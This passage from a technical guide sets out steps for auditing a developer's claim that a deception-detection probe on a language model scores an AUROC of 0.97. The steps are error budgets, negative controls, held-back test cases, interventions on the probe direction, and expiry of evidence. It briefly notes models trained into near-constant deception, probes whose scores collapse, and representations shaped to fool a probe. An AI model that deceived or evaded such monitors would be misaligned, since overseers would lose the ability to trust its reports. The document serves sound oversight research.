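The auditor next recomputes the AUROC of 0.97 from the developer's recorded artifacts, such as the stored transcripts, the saved probe and the software versions. The auditor should use repeated runs on the same system to decide how far the recomputed value may differ from the original, and should compare individual verdicts as well as the AUROC.

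Rerunning the developer's script will reproduce any mistakes in it. The auditor should therefore write a second scoring program from the written description of the method and compare its scores with the script's. Cooney and colleagues found the threshold error in the best-known deception probe when they couldn't match its published recall.

### Vary the choices that should not matter

In the fourth step, the auditor refits the probe with other reasonable choices. Eight training contrasts, three layers, two sets of facts and five seeds give 240 probes. The model processes only 16 sets of texts, because one pass supplies the activations for every layer and the seeds affect only the fitting.

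Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the fragile findings from such tests along with the robust ones. Méloux and colleagues similarly ask researchers who look for circuits to report how much a circuit and its error rate vary between bootstrap samples, to justify their analysis settings, and to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. By this standard, a developer whose probe reaches 0.97 under only one of eight contrasts has to disclose the results from the other seven.

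These refits show whether another competent team would have reached a similar result, and so whether 0.97 reflects the model or mostly the developer's choices. They don't change the recall of the saved probe, which is a fixed list of numbers.

### An error budget for the 0.97

An error budget combines the separate sources of variation. If they are independent, their variances add:

σ_total = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²)

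The standard deviations in this table are illustrative.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation in AUROC | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe seed | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.6% |
| Data sample | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2.4% |
| Layer | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 9.7% |
| Training contrast | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 87.3% |
| All four | 0.064 | 0.004125 | 100% |

The standard deviation across contrasts is three times that across layers. In Natarajan and colleagues' results for Llama, the ratio is about 3.5. The standard deviation across data samples is roughly what a test set of 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts would produce at an AUROC of 0.97.

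A developer who trains the probe with ten seeds and reports "0.97 ± 0.005" understates the spread about thirteenfold. More seeds wouldn't help, since eliminating seed variation entirely would still leave a total spread of 0.064. If the developer could justify one contrast before testing, the total spread would fall to 0.023.

The formula fails when the sources aren't independent. For example, the best layer may depend on the contrast. This interaction is a fifth source of variation, and a standard deviation of 0.03 for it would bring the total to 0.071. Natarajan and colleagues found only minor interactions between contrasts and sets of facts, but a different model or a wider range of layers could give a different result. Choices can also be correlated, as when a team that adopts a better contrast also searches for a better layer. A correlation ρ between two sources adds 2ρσ₁σ₂ to the variance.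 With a correlation of 0.5 between layer and contrast, the total is 0.073, and if all four sources were perfectly correlated, it would be 0.095.

Transcripts may also depend on each other. If 200 transcripts come from 20 scenarios, ten from each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the sampling variance is larger by a factor of about 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard deviation for the data sample rises from 0.01 to 0.019. This hardly affects the total in the table, but it nearly doubles the uncertainty for an auditor testing only the saved probe.

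NIST recommends a statistical model called a generalized linear mixed model, which can separate variation between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question, and demonstrates it on 22 language models. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but on one set they answered each question more consistently and their accuracy varied more from question to question. An auditor could use the same method to separate differences between scenarios from inconsistency within them. The method needs more assumptions than a simple average, but it includes ways to check some of them.

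### When the worst case matters more

A mean score of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.064 would give a range that extends above 1, the highest possible score. The auditor should therefore report the individual scores of the refitted probes, including the lowest.

The lowest score matters for another reason. Users may mostly meet the kind of lie that the probe detects worst, and anyone trying to evade the probe will look for that kind. Barez and colleagues define a measure of sensitivity to analysis settings that uses the extremes:

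sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

The sensitivity measure can also be applied to kinds of deception. In Natarajan and colleagues' tests, the default probe's AUROC on ten test sets averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, for a sensitivity of 0.89. The standard deviation between test sets was 0.165, more than twice the total in the error budget. The kind of deception may therefore be the largest source of variation, and it is not among the four sources in the budget. The auditor should keep it separate from the budget and report a result for each kind, because an average could hide a kind on which the probe does worse than chance. The range tends to widen as an auditor tries more settings or test sets, so the report should also state how many were tried.

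### Run controls that ought to fail

A negative control repeats the measurement after removing whatever should make it work. The auditor needs four.

- **Random labels.** Shuffle the labels within each scenario and refit the probe, which also gives a form of selectivity. If the real labels beat all of 99 shuffles, the chance of that happening by luck is 1%.
- **Random directions.** Score the same transcripts along 1,000 random directions, with the better sign for each. If 50 of them reach 0.90, the two groups of transcripts differ in some way that is easy to detect, and 0.97 is less impressive. Barez and colleagues also suggest comparisons with principal components and single neurons.
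- **Mismatched evidence.** Give the person or program writing the report scores from other transcripts, as in Yoo's shuffled control. The conclusions should change.
- **A text-only baseline.** Give the transcripts to a language model or a trained reader without the activations.

Suppose the text-only reader reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts, and the probe reaches 0.97. If the errors of the two methods have a correlation of 0.5, the probe's lead is only about 1.4 standard deviations, which isn't enough to show that the activations add anything. The probe might still catch lies that the text-only reader misses.

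### Test on cases the auditor built and kept back

The sixth step uses transcripts that the developer has never seen. The auditor should include pressure to lie and the lie itself in every combination:

| | Model lies | Model answers honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt encourages lying | Instructed or pressured lie | Honest answer under pressure |
| Prompt doesn't encourage lying | Uninstructed lie | Ordinary honest answer |

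Test sets often compare only the top left and bottom right cells, which a detector of deceptive prompts can separate perfectly. Natarajan and colleagues give an example from the top right cell. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson was asked whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes, and it answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on a contrast about overt lies did not.

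The auditor should also test kinds of deception that the developer didn't choose. Natarajan and colleagues generated test sets for 16 kinds, such as bluffs, evasions and forgeries, and trained a probe for each. The matching probe beat the default one on 12 of 16, but it was among the best three on only eight. So a developer can't assume that a probe trained for one kind of deception is the best one for detecting it.

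The auditor may have to send these transcripts to the developer's servers to score them. *Frontier AI Auditing* says companies should commit not to view, keep or train on such material without the auditor's consent. It also suggests adding canary data, which can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test. The auditor should divide the transcripts into batches and save some batches for the next checkpoint, in case the first one leaks.

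A public body could keep such a collection. NIST has launched a program that tests volunteers' AI models on blind data in a sequestered environment. According to the program's road map, NIST will supply common data, metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks concern image analysis, so the program can't yet help auditors test for deception, but a similar arrangement would spare each auditor from building new test cases.

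### Intervene on the direction

This step is necessary only if the developer claims that the model uses the probe's direction when it lies. The auditor removes the direction and measures how much the behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues define necessity as

necessity = 1 − (behaviour after removal) / (behaviour before removal).

Suppose the model lies on 40% of test prompts, and on 30% after the auditor removes the probe's direction. The direction's necessity is the relative drop, 25%. If removing random directions of the same size lowers the rate to 38% on average, their necessity is 5%. The probe's direction therefore has a larger effect, provided that the random results don't vary too widely.

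Specificity is the change in the target behaviour as a share of the changes in all tested behaviours. If lying falls by 10 points, refusals by 4 and accuracy by 6, specificity is 10/20, or 0.5. Adding control behaviours can only lower this figure, so the auditor should choose them in advance.

The result may also depend on the strength of the intervention. Méloux and colleagues recommend trying a range of strengths. When they added noise to GPT-2's inputs, the important components changed with the amplitude of the noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. An auditor who steers at only one strength could miss such a change.

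A direction may detect deception without controlling it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports such dissociations and cites related work by Galeone and colleagues, who found that the direction for recognising a subject was orthogonal to the direction for refusing to answer questions about it.

### State the scope and when the evidence expires

In the last step, the auditor states what the result covers and when it stops being valid. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety configuration and route of deployment, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when any of these changes materially. It proposes annual or semiannual reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, additional reviews after events such as releases, and continuous monitoring for what changes fastest.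 It also acknowledges that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger recertification.

A cautious rule for a probe is that the evidence expires with any new checkpoint, however small the update. It should also expire if the developer substantially changes the system prompt, connects new tools, trains against the probe or learns the contents of the held-back tests. If the number format or serving software changes, the auditor should rerun the probe on stored transcripts, and can keep the rest of the evidence if the verdicts stay the same. A time limit of perhaps six months would allow for changes in how people use the model.

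An auditor who checks a probe early in training can see a good result and wrongly assume that it will last. In three reinforcement-learning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu found that a final-layer truth probe's scores collapsed only as the model came close to deceiving on every trial where the game called for deception. Information about the truth remained decodable in the middle layers, though by a different measure, so a second probe there may be a useful backup.

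### A published pilot in six clauses

Seth and Sankarapu have written the closest published equivalent of such a procedure, a pilot with six clauses that a developer and an outside verifier could put in a contract.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1, claim | The developer claims that the model reliably does something in a stated context, and the verifier can decide whether it does on a held-out set that the verifier controls |
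| P2, evidence | The developer supplies refusal statistics, a linear probe, a patching result, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training |
| P3, thresholds | An independent body or the verifier sets minimums in advance: a probe AUROC of 0.95, an ablation effect of 1.5 standard deviations, and a positive before-and-after difference |
| P4, rerun | The verifier reproduces each result in a secure enclave with the developer's published code and logs any deviation |
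| P5, compute | The parties fix a budget in advance, for example one day on an Nvidia H100 chip |
| P6, publication | The verifier publishes the outcome, whether or not the results reproduced |

P3 lets the parties agree on stricter thresholds but not looser ones, so a developer cannot negotiate a weaker standard. P6 prevents the developer from hiding a failure. Both rules would improve on most private contracts.

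The thresholds are weak. The developer's 0.97 clears the first even if the probe's recall is low at a strict classification threshold. The second depends on which variation the standard deviation measures. If the standard deviation of refusal rates is four points across sets of prompts, the effect has to be six points, but if it is half a point across reruns, 0.75 points is enough. The third is met by a positive difference of any size, so if safety training had changed nothing, noise alone would meet it about half the time.

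P4 mainly tests whether the developer's results repeat, because the verifier follows the developer's code, including its choice of layer and contrast. The compute budget allows further tests. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about a day to pass 240 million tokens (120,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens) through a model with 70 billion parameters. A model of that size doesn't fit in one chip's memory, but the parties could split the same budget across several chips. Refitting 240 probes would use a small part of that budget, so the contract could also require the variations in the error budget.

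Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching tests are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching is not yet practical in enclaves for models above 405 billion. They also warn that a developer could train a model to produce a representation suited to the probe, and that reproducing a probe's result does not verify the property.

### What the steps cost, and which ones a developer can defeat

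The table lists the origin of each step and the access and labour it requires. "Synthesis" marks parts that combine results from several studies and don't appear in any of the proposals in this form. AL2 lets an auditor read some activations, and AL3 lets them change activations. The labour figures are rough guesses, in working days for one experienced person.

| Step | Origin | Access | Days | If the developer supplies both the metric and the test data |
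|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the claim | Seth and Sankarapu, NIST; the limits are synthesis | Documents | 2–3 | Still works |
| Fix the rules | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Documents | 1–2 | Fails, because the developer already knows the results |
| Rerun | ISA 500, Seth and Sankarapu; the second program is synthesis | AL2 | 2–5 | Works, but confirms only the calculation |
| Vary the choices | Barez and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues; the budget is synthesis | AL2, several layers | 5–10 | Exposes a lucky probe, but not a biased test set |
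| Negative controls | Barez and colleagues, Yoo; the set of four is synthesis | AL2 | 5–8 | Mostly works, but can miss a cue in every transcript |
| Held-back cases | *Frontier AI Auditing*; the four cells are synthesis | AL2, new conversations | 30–60 | Fails by definition |
| Intervene | Barez and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues | AL3 | 10–20 | Shows an effect only on the developer's prompts |
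| Scope and expiry | *Frontier AI Auditing*; the triggers are synthesis | Notice of changes | 1–2, plus retests | Fails, because the auditor has no independent cases for a retest |

The protocol takes about 56 to 110 person-days. More than half of that time goes to the held-back cases, because people have to establish what the model believed in them. Three to six people could finish within the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests. An auditor with less time should drop the intervention first, unless the developer claims to have found a mechanism. The auditor should cut the held-back cases last, because they are the main protection against a test set that suits the probe.

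### Minimum tests for each kind of claim

Few audits need all eight steps. The table covers claims that developers may support with internal metrics.

| Claim | Minimum tests | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The served model is the audited one | Comparison of activations on stored tokens, measured against the noise between reruns | Differences well above that noise |
| The probe still works after an update | Saved and refitted probes on labelled transcripts from the new checkpoint | The saved probe misses lies that the refitted one catches |
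| The model deceived someone in this transcript | Evidence about its belief that doesn't come from the probe | Evidence that it believed its answer or was openly playing a role |
| The probe detects named kinds of lie | Fixed threshold, held-back cases of each kind, text-only baseline | Recall or false alarms outside the agreed limits |
| The model represents deception in a simple form | Varied seeds, data, layers and contrasts; random labels and directions; held-back cases | The result depends on one contrast or on a cue |
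| The model uses that representation when it lies | The tests in the row above, plus removal and patching | No more effect than random directions |
| The model rarely deceives in a stated use | A tested detector, a fair sample of real use, human review of flagged and unflagged answers | Confirmed lies above the stated rate |
| The model has no hidden objective | No sufficient set of tests exists yet; tests on planted objectives and a search of the training data can lower the probability | One confirmed objective |
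| The system is acceptably safe | A safety case that says which steps depend on the probe, with separate tests of the other safeguards | A serious route to harm that no safeguard covers |

A developer may refuse one of these tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, and that disputes be arbitrated fairly. If the developer in the example won't let the auditor score held-back transcripts, the audit report should say that the claim about detecting lies is unsupported and should not present the 0.97 as a partial pass.
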